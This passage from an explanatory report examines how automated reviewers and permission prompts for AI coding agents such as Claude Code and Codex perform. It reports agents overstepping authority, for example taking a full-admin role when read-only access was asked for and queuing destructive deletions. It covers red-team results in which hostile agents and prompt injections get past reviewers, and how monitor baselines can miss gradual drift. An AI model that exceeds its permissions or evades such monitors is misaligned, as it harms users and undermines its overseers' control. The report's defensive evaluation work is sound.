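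The 84% fall in questions measures how much less often users are interrupted, not how much safer the agent is. The sandbox made those questions unnecessary by limiting what commands could do, regardless of how carefully users would have answered them. The remaining 16% probably concern more consequential actions. Anthropic does not report whether users refuse more of these than before, which would show whether people pay more attention when they get fewer questions.

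Other data suggest that the kind of question matters. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a danger, but the contrast shows that people don't approve everything by reflex. Plans come up far less often than permission prompts and describe the task in terms the user cares about, while a prompt may show only a command. An operator who wants a person to judge crossings might therefore ask rarely and explain what the action would do to the user's work.

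Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in its earlier accounts of 2026 and 97% in August. If the two figures measure the same thing, refusals fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed. Anthropic also found that experienced users automatically approved actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They were watching for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. The company doubts that this will work well as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

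Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The benefit and the risk both come from the agent working for seven hours with nobody watching.

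Vorwerck also reports that the reviewer denied at least one action in about 10% of one team's sessions at Gusto, a software company. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work", but it is weak evidence because false alarms alone might account for the figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a reviewer that checks 26 harmless actions in a session has about a 10% chance of wrongly denying at least one (1 − 0.996^26), and sessions could easily be that long. Someone would have to read the denials to learn how many prevented harm.

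Anthropic describes three denials from its own use. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. These were real near misses, though Anthropic selected them. All three actions involved services outside the developer's machine, so a trigger at the edge of a sandbox with no network access would also have fired.

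Some people leave auto mode for higher-stakes work. A cloud engineer at Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Two engineers, one at Nuro and one at Garner Health, keep control of messages or code reviews that go to other people. Vorwerck's article is marketing for the product and features satisfied customers, so it is weak evidence of how common these habits are. These habits still make any comparison between auto mode and manual approval harder to interpret.

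### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic made one such comparison using sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions, which all came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis, for review. Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage to a live service, such as deleting rows from its database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

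Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic examined, and the result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers.

However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, it would be 2.4%. The published gap would appear even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor the share flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

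Users also chose their own mode. If others behave like the engineer at Gusto, manual sessions include more work on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto-mode sessions can run for hours, which gives them more chances to go wrong and could make auto mode look worse than it is. Without data on the tasks and the number of actions, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

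Under "manual approval", a harmful action may have run without a person examining it. By June 2026, about half of active users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. The comparison is therefore between auto mode and manual approval as people actually use it. This is the right comparison for choosing a default, but it can't show how auto mode compares with a person who reads every request. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

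The grading adds some uncertainty because Anthropic does not report how often people agreed with the model's grades, or whether the model could detect which mode a session had used. Assigning users to a mode at random would remove most of these problems. The August change of default might also help, since it moved many people into auto mode for reasons unrelated to their tasks.

Serious harm still occurred in auto mode, but even if the 2.4% figure is accurate, Anthropic does not say how often the reviewer allowed the harmful action and how often the action never reached the reviewer. This breakdown matters most for drawing a boundary, because actions that never reach the reviewer call for a tighter boundary, while errors of judgement call for a better reviewer. Counting the actions that never reached the reviewer would also help to estimate s.

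### Changes up to December 2026

Auto mode began as a research preview for teams. On 14 August Anthropic started making it the default for individual and team subscribers and stopped charging them for the computing its reviewer uses. By late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan and cloud provider, for users with a recent version. Unattended runs and organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. In unattended runs, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or program approves it.

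The reviewer's rules have changed too. In March they blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. Anthropic relaxed this in stages, and auto mode now allows pushes to any branch of the current repository unless the branch's name marks it as a release target or the content breaks another rule. But the rules now also block disabling a security test, merging a code change that no human has approved, and starting another agent without approvals or a sandbox. The default reviewing model is also newer, so the 0.4% false-positive rate from March is for a system that Anthropic has since replaced.

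In September the reviewing model could approve a command to delete the user's home folder or the whole file system. By November Anthropic had changed Claude Code so that, by default, it no longer left recognised commands of this kind to the model. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The loss would be enormous, and a fixed rule does little harm because legitimate uses are rare.

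Permission to use the network has become narrower. Previously, when the reviewer allowed a sandboxed command to contact a server, later commands could use the same permission until new content entered the conversation. Now the agent lists the servers that a command needs, the reviewer judges the list and the command together, and the approval covers only that command. By contrast, another addition, Code Mode, lets one review cover several tool calls. The agent writes a program that makes the calls, and the reviewer checks the program once before it runs instead of checking each call.

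Anthropic's servers now check the actions in some sessions, as part of the main model's own requests. If a server reviewing a session returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. A technical fault can therefore stop useful work, but it doesn't let an unreviewed action through.

There is less information about how Auto-review has changed. According to OpenAI's May documentation, requests still went to the user unless the user chose the automated reviewer. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a new version, and OpenAI has since described combining Auto-review with the Codex sandbox for persistent agents. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sandbox as a set of file and network limits that the user controls on macOS, Linux and Windows.

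Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix on 18 November for a fault that could remove existing sandbox restrictions when permissions changed or when Codex started a subordinate thread of work. Such a fault is especially serious in a design like Auto-review, because once a restriction disappears, the agent no longer needs to ask for an exception to it, so the reviewer never receives a request.

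## Controlled tests of the reviewers

The reviewer can still misjudge a request that reaches it. Data from ordinary use seldom show how often this happens, because nobody has checked which of the approved actions were harmful. Researchers therefore test reviewers on actions already labelled harmful or harmless. Most of these tests measure r_out, the reviewer's recall on the actions it sees. They usually don't measure s, the share of harmful actions that cross the boundary.

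### Auto mode's two checks

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by employees, used to measure the false-positive rate. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

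| Test set | Measure | Fast check alone | Fast and slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow check can clear an action but never add a block. If 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful, adding the slow check avoids about 810 wrong blocks and lets through about one more harmful action. This is worthwhile if the extra harmful action does less damage than some 780 wrong blocks, each of which usually makes the agent retry once. That is probably the case if the action deletes a test file, but probably not if it deletes a customer database.

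The reviewer missed nine of 52 overeager actions, or 17%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If the harmful actions nobody noticed were subtler, the reviewer would probably miss a larger share of them. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it accounts only for chance, not for any difference between synthetic and real leaks.

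### Taking related consent as permission

Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer misjudged what the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite a branch's history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

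A user can also give real consent to a command without knowing what it does. Wu and colleagues describe two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a requested database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode's reviewer had no evidence of either side effect. When the reviewer in Wu and colleagues' own system received a short report of what each command had done in a trial run, it blocked both, and the agent finished the tasks another way. The report raised the reviewing cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task and left the typical delay at about three seconds.

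*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts designed to be ambiguous. The prompts asked for old code branches to be deleted, computing jobs cancelled, services restarted or stored files removed. They varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. In each case, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised, and there were similar items nearby that belonged to other people or other tickets. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something.

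| Route | Harmful actions | Blocked | Harmless actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the reviewer | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| Edit in the project folder, no review | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

This is one of the few tests that measure both parts of the earlier formula. The reviewer received 64% of the harmful actions and blocked 30% of those, so overall recall was 19% and auto mode missed the other 81% (95% interval about 74% to 87%). If the reviewer had seen every action and blocked harmful ones at the same rate, it would still have missed 70% of them, so its judgement was a bigger problem in this test than the boundary.

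The reviewer was stricter when a request involved important shared systems, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate was 75% for these requests, compared with 88% for low-risk ones, but auto mode also blocked 35% of harmless actions, compared with 9%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

These rates are of little use for judging ordinary work. Ji and colleagues call their test a stress test and warn against comparing its results with Anthropic's 17%, which came from accidental oversteps in real sessions. The 64% figure depends heavily on the set-up, in which files in the project folder stood in for job queues and cloud storage, and editing a file counted as deleting what it represented. In most companies those records are on a server, and an agent would have to change them through a command or a web request, which auto mode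 does review. The test was also run before Anthropic gave the reviewer extra facts about code destinations and unsaved work.

### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

OpenAI tested its reviewer mainly on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 with a low setting for reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Synthetic test | Recall |
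|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, three categories | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The overeager cases include unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The three prompt-injection categories are running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside service. The wider figure, which OpenAI gives in a footnote, also covers destructive deletion and tampering with data. Recall on those added categories must have been well below 90%; it would have been about 81% if they made up half the cases. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed those actions because it did not consider them serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. If so, some of the misses reflect disagreement over the labels.

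MonitoringBench is a public set of recorded attacks. OpenAI scored it differently, counting a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in it. This makes a high score easier to reach. A reviewer that rejected 1% of actions at random would catch about 18% of 20-action runs (1 − 0.99^20) without recognising any harm.

OpenAI's 90.3% isn't directly comparable to the 83% recall implied by Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two companies used different cases, and OpenAI's were synthetic. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases it used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Its human and automated testers found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

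### People and auto mode on the same commands

In an August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic compared these miss rates with those of the people a reviewer replaces. The testers saw a dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. A research company had recruited them, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

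Besides the overall rates of 13.6% for testers and 89% for auto mode, Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. That is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

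Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Having one of these testers check every command auto mode allowed would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long a session lasted, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Approval fatigue is the most likely explanation for the fall, but the figures may exaggerate its effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline reflects a comparison between different people. Someone who clicks without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Fatigue also cannot be the main reason for the low overall rate, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.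 Asking people less often would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers were probably less careful because none of their own code was at stake, but they may have been more careful because they knew they were being assessed. The study also doesn't report how often either side raised false alarms, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

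### Would careful experts do better?

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Five professional penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, reviewed 4,897 tool calls by AI agents doing similar work. They saw the client's instructions and the full record up to each call, and judged whether the call went beyond what the client had allowed. They were unanimous on 88.1% of calls. They disagreed on the other 11.9%, a larger share than the 7.7% that the majority judged to be violations.

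To measure how well one expert matched the others, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are true:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each of the five experts was scored against the majority of the other four. Their F1 scores averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. A reviewer with 78% recall and 78% precision would score 0.78. This suggests that experts who read the whole record and know what to look for do far better than the paid testers did. But the experts were labelling records after the fact, without an unfinished task of their own, and few developers could give every prompt that much attention. Even under these conditions, the experts often disagreed about what the client's instructions permitted.

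### What a reviewer needs to see, and what it costs

Caldwell and colleagues used the experts' labels to score automated reviewers in a larger test. The 100 agent runs came from tasks in which the easiest way to reach the goal was to break the client's limits, for example by using a server the agent had been told not to touch. Eight models judged every call before it would run, at five levels of context. At the lowest level, the model saw only a general policy and the proposed call. The next three levels added, in turn, the user's request, the earlier tool calls, and summaries of their results. At the highest level, the model saw everything, including the agent's reasoning.

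| Reviewer and context | Recall | Precision | Calls flagged | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, policy only | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 13.3% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2, everything | 86% | 53% | 12.6% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request | 94% | 39% | 18.8% | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, everything | 84% | 46% | 13.9% | $17.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request | 81% | 42% | 14.7% | $2.03 |
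| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request and earlier calls | 43% | 58% | 5.6% | $4.37 |

When they could not see the user's request, seven of the eight models caught almost none of the forbidden calls. The general policy did not specify which servers this client had put off limits, so the calls looked normal. An operator who uses one fixed set of rules for every task would have the same problem whenever the limits are set in the request.

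More context did not reliably help beyond that. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, adding the earlier calls raised recall from 79% to 87%, but then showing it everything almost doubled the cost for little benefit. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the earlier calls cut recall by nearly half, to 43%. This result is relevant to auto mode because its reviewer in March was the same model and also saw the user's messages and the tool calls. However, the instructions and the work were different, so 43% is not an estimate of auto mode's recall. The best context depends on the model, so an operator should repeat the comparison after changing reviewers.

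The researchers recommend GLM-5.2 with the request and earlier calls when cost matters, and Claude Opus 4.8 with only the request when a missed violation would be unacceptable. GLM-5.2 with everything had the highest F1, 0.66, still below the experts' 0.78.

At about a third of a cent per call, reviewing everything looks affordable. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions and 700 crossings, a review at that price would be worthwhile inside the envelope for any loss above about $17, counting only the computing charge. False alarms are a larger burden. GLM-5.2's precision of 50% implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless calls. If only one call in 1,000 were a violation and this false-positive rate stayed the same, about 1% of its alarms would be true. The rate would probably be lower on everyday work, because these tasks were full of near misses, but it would have to fall a long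 way before most alarms were true.

Each configuration ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. All tasks came from one field, and nobody tried to deceive the reviewers. Settings that show a reviewer more of the record also expose it to text an attacker may have written, and the benchmark does not measure that risk.

### Three tiers of review

ScopeJudge sends every call to the same model. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives most actions a lightweight check and uses capable models only for the rest. The system works with four coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and mainly defends against malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent downloads to handle a kind of task.

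Before an agent first uses a skill, ClawSentry reviews the whole package. It uses fixed rules to check for known dangers and a model to examine unclear cases across several files. The verdict stands until the package or the review policy changes.

Once the agent is working, each action first meets a layer of fixed rules. Unclear actions go to a model that reads them once, and those that remain unclear go to a second reviewing agent, which can search the workspace for evidence but cannot change anything. A risk score helps to choose the tier:

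base = w₁ × max(tool danger, target sensitivity, command danger) + w₂ × recent risk in the session + w₃ × distrust of the agent

risk score = base × (1 + λ × signs of prompt injection ÷ 3)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part matters, and λ sets how much signs of injection raise the total. Taking the maximum of the first three measures avoids counting one danger three times, since a command that deletes a password file would otherwise score for the tool, the file and the command. ClawSentry also keeps a record of what it has denied during a session and checks for attempts to achieve the same effect by other means.

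In a test with five reviewing models, the fixed rules checked 8,310 events. The first model reviewed 1,036 of them and the reviewing agent reviewed 114, so model reviews equalled 13.8% of events. The developers give no figures for money or delay. The saving depends on the cost of the agent's reviews, which take several steps each. If each cost ten times as much as a review by the first model, the total would be about 26% of the cost of having the first model review every event.

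On SkillsSafety, a benchmark of 155 cases, unprotected agents carried out the attack in 33.5% to 49.7% of cases, depending on the agent and model. With ClawSentry the range was 9.1% to 15.0%. The unprotected figures came from the benchmark's own publication, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. A smaller comparison on 60 cases held everything else constant:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
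|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| claude-guardrails, a set of fixed rules | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| ClawSentry | 8.6% | 19.0% |

The simple rules made almost no difference because they examined one command at a time, without considering the package behind it or earlier denials. The developers also tested ClawSentry with individual parts removed. Attack success rose from 12.7% to 23.7% without the package review, and to 19.3% without the memory of denials. With about 60 cases in each condition, these increases amount to only seven and four cases, so they are weak evidence of how much each part contributes.

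ClawSentry hardly hindered agents using clean skills, which completed 98.7% of 58 tasks across four configurations, compared with 100% without it. It reduced completion more when a skill was poisoned. In another 60-case sample, agents completed 50.0% of tasks with a clean skill, 31.7% with a poisoned one, and 25.0% with a poisoned one under ClawSentry. Most of the drop was therefore due to the poisoned skill itself. ClawSentry can ask a person about uncertain actions, but it blocked them in these unattended tests, so some of the remaining loss might disappear in normal use.

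When ClawSentry responded to a suspicious package by blocking it, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 24.6% when it only warned the agent. So although warnings worked well in ProbGuard's household tests, they may not work as well on an agent that has read an attacker's instructions.

The attackers in these benchmarks did not know about ClawSentry, and someone who studied its rules might do better.

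### Outside tests of auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in auto mode. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes Apollo's three kinds of test: harmful steps of varying severity inserted into records of real coding sessions, existing benchmarks, and live trials with an agent playing the attacker. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about the surroundings. Apollo tested the improved auto mode on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

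Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the held-out attacks with the ones it had used to improve the reviewer. The result for the held-out attacks alone is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. If the miss rate for the held-out attacks had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Anthropic does not say whether the change caused more false alarms. It describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

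Some of Apollo's findings reflected disagreement about when a reviewer should step in. The reviewer could act when an agent writes a risky change, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks more harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. Testers have to decide which approach is correct before they can count misses.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each ten times.

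| Agent | Without a reviewer | With its reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (three recent Claude models) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The percentages are shares of attacks that succeeded. Anthropic presents the result as evidence for auto mode, but the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto mode therefore had perhaps two successful attacks to prevent in more than 2,000 attempts, far too few to measure its contribution. The test is more informative about Auto-review, since attacks on Codex succeeded about 69% less often with it.

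Several conditions limit the comparison between the two products. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that was not included in the test. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not include the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools, and Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models. The test also did not cover a new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

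None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if they were all independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. The ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, however, and if the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample, the upper limit is about 4%. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, Willison (2026) described a report by security researcher Johann Rehberger of a new attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time.

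Reviewers do much worse against an agent that keeps trying to defeat them. Remedios, Storf and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Auto Mode*, found that auto mode and Codex's reviewer failed to block more than 55% of attacks by an agent set up to be hostile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that was shown only their actions more often than earlier models did.

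### From synthetic attacks to real harm

A low miss rate can mean that the reviewer is good or that the test attacks were weak. AISI separated these possibilities by testing one monitor, which OpenAI formerly used in production, against different attacks. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers produced them. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Davies (2026) reports that the miss rate for attacks produced by a single method ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far the researchers had optimised them. The researchers had practised only against other monitors, so someone with access to the real one might evade it more often.

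Synthetic attacks can also be too easy to catch. The record of an invented attack may contain signs that a real one would lack, such as an agent discussing a secret task that appears nowhere in its visible instructions. A monitor might then detect the sign rather than the harm. Because tests can either overstate or understate how well a monitor works, a developer can't treat a result as the best or the worst case. Davies concludes that the developer needs a separate argument for why the test attacks are informative about real use, and that how to make a convincing one is still an open problem.

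A synthetic test also cannot measure how much real harm crosses the boundary, because its designers choose where the harm takes place. OpenAI's recall figures cover only cases that had already reached the reviewer, which amounts to setting s at 100%. If nothing else checks what happens inside the sandbox, a recall of 90% on those cases could mean an overall recall anywhere from near zero to 90%.

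A controlled test also cannot show how often an agent attempts something harmful. If monitoring catches 90% of harmful attempts overall, an agent that makes ten a year would succeed about once, and one that makes a thousand would succeed about a hundred times.

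## Gradual change that trips no trigger

Most controlled tests judge a reviewer on single actions or single runs, but harm can also build up over weeks, in steps too small to fire a trigger. This drift takes four forms. None requires intent to do harm, though the fourth can involve it.

| Form of drift | Example | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour changes slowly | Over several model updates, a coding agent goes from reading 40 files a day to reading 80 | No |
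| A self-updating baseline follows the change | The monitor relearns what is normal every night, until 80 files a day looks normal | No |
| People widen the envelope | A developer lets one more command run without review each week | No, although a person chooses each exception |
| Harmless-looking steps add up | An agent restarts a service so often that nobody can use it | Sometimes |

Small steps that add up to a large change can be deliberate, as when someone splits a large payment to stay below a reporting limit, or they can come from an agent that keeps retrying after an error. Different forms of gradual change can also reinforce one another. If an agent gradually requests more permissions, its user may grant exceptions to stop the prompts, and the monitor then learns the wider behaviour as normal.

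### A baseline that follows the behaviour

A monitor with a learned baseline usually has to update it, because legitimate work changes. One common method is a weighted average of the newest observation and the old baseline:

new baseline = λ × today's value + (1 − λ) × old baseline

At each update, the baseline closes a fraction λ of the gap between itself and the agent's behaviour. If the behaviour also rises by d before each update, then:

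next gap = (1 − λ) × current gap + d

The gap stops growing when each update closes as much as the next rise adds, so it settles at:

settled gap = d ÷ λ

The account in the earlier example reads 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and its trigger is set four standard deviations (40 files) above the baseline. Suppose λ is 10% and an agent using the account reads one more file each day than the day before. Leaving random variation aside, the gap between the daily count and the baseline is 1 file on the first day, 1.9 on the second and 2.71 on the third, and it levels off at 10. After a year the agent reads 405 files a day, about ten times as many as at the start, and the trigger has never fired. It would not fire for any steady growth of less than 4 files a day.

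A slower baseline leaves a larger gap. With λ at 2%, the gap would approach 50 files, and the trigger would fire after 80 days. But that baseline would also take longer to adjust to a legitimate change.

With a fixed reference, the gap is the whole change since the start. The same threshold would trigger on day 41, when the agent reads 81 files. The drawback is more false alarms when the work changes. If the team takes on a larger project and the agent now has good reason to read 70 files a day, the threshold of 80 is only one standard deviation away. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, the trigger fires on about one day in six, compared with one in 30,000 before. The self-updating baseline would have closed half of that 30-file gap within a week, but with a fixed reference, someone has to decide that the new level is legitimate and reset the reference.

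### Adding up small deviations

A trigger that looks at one day at a time discards the evidence from the days before. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine has gone slightly out of adjustment. For an upward change:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

Here yₙ is how far the newest observation lies above the reference, in standard deviations, and the test raises an alarm when the running sum C exceeds a threshold h. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains why the formula subtracts k and resets the sum to zero. A plain running total wanders further from zero over time, even when nothing has changed. Subtracting k pulls the sum down during normal operation, so only a lasting rise can push it up. The reset prevents a long normal period from building up a large negative sum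 that would hide a later change. Operators usually set k to half the size of the shift they want to detect quickly.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through a simulated series with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at observation 8.

| Observation | Deviation from reference (y) | Running sum (C) |
|---|---|---|
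| 1 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth after the change. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not have fired, since the largest deviation was 2.14, and it came before the change.

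The chapter also gives the average number of observations before each kind of alarm:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation alarm | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simpler alarm and raises fewer false alarms. JMP's *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart* cites the same ratio from a 1976 paper. The simpler alarm is slightly faster for large jumps, so quality engineers often run both.

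CUSUM can be combined with either kind of baseline. For the account whose reading grows by one file a day, again without random variation, the four combinations perform very differently:

| Monitor | First alarm | Files read that day |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updating baseline, four-standard-deviation trigger | Never | – |
| Self-updating baseline, CUSUM | Day 25 | 65 |
| Fixed reference, four-standard-deviation trigger | Day 41 | 81 |
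| Fixed reference, CUSUM | Day 15 | 55 |

CUSUM detects much of the gradual change that the moving baseline misses, because a settled gap of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the sum every day. But if the agent's reading grew by less than half a file a day, the gap would settle below k and add nothing. Only the fixed reference would eventually reveal growth that slow.

Many useful measures of an agent are counts, such as access requests per day, and CUSUM has a version for them. If an agent normally makes 4 requests a day and the operator wants to notice a rise to 6, the best value of k is (6 − 4) ÷ (ln 6 − ln 4), or about 4.9. Each day, the operator adds the number of requests minus 4.9 to the sum.

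These figures assume that one observation does not influence the next. An agent's daily activity probably breaks this assumption, since a big task can raise activity all week. In Bourazas's example, a test was designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations on average. When half of each deviation carried over to the next observation, it raised one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each observation from earlier ones and add up only the prediction errors. The operator has to keep the prediction model fixed, or the model may adjust to drift as a moving baseline does.

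An operator can also make the test more sensitive when change is most likely, for example by starting the sum halfway to the threshold after a model update. According to the textbook chapter, this shortens the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, but false alarms come every 430 observations instead of every 465.

After an alarm, the last time the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began. In the series above, that estimate is observation 2, six observations too early. An investigator could use the estimate to decide which model updates and settings to check, but the test cannot show whether the change is harmful.

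### Exceptions that accumulate

A fixed reference for behaviour does not help if people keep changing what the agent is permitted to do. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in a user's settings until someone deletes it, so the share can keep growing even if people write fewer new rules each month.

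Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one allowing an interpreter, such as Python, but it does not say whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter runs any program it is given, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to full access. The share of all active users who had given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell was therefore either 48%, which is nearly everyone who had written a rule, or about a quarter.

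Users also widen an agent's permitted bounds without writing rules. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some time or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

None of this requires bad intent. A developer who has approved the same test script twenty times has a good reason to stop the prompts, and adding exceptions for routine work is a sensible way to fix a boundary that is too narrow, as the hospital overrides showed. The danger is that nobody checks how far the exceptions, taken together, have widened the boundary.

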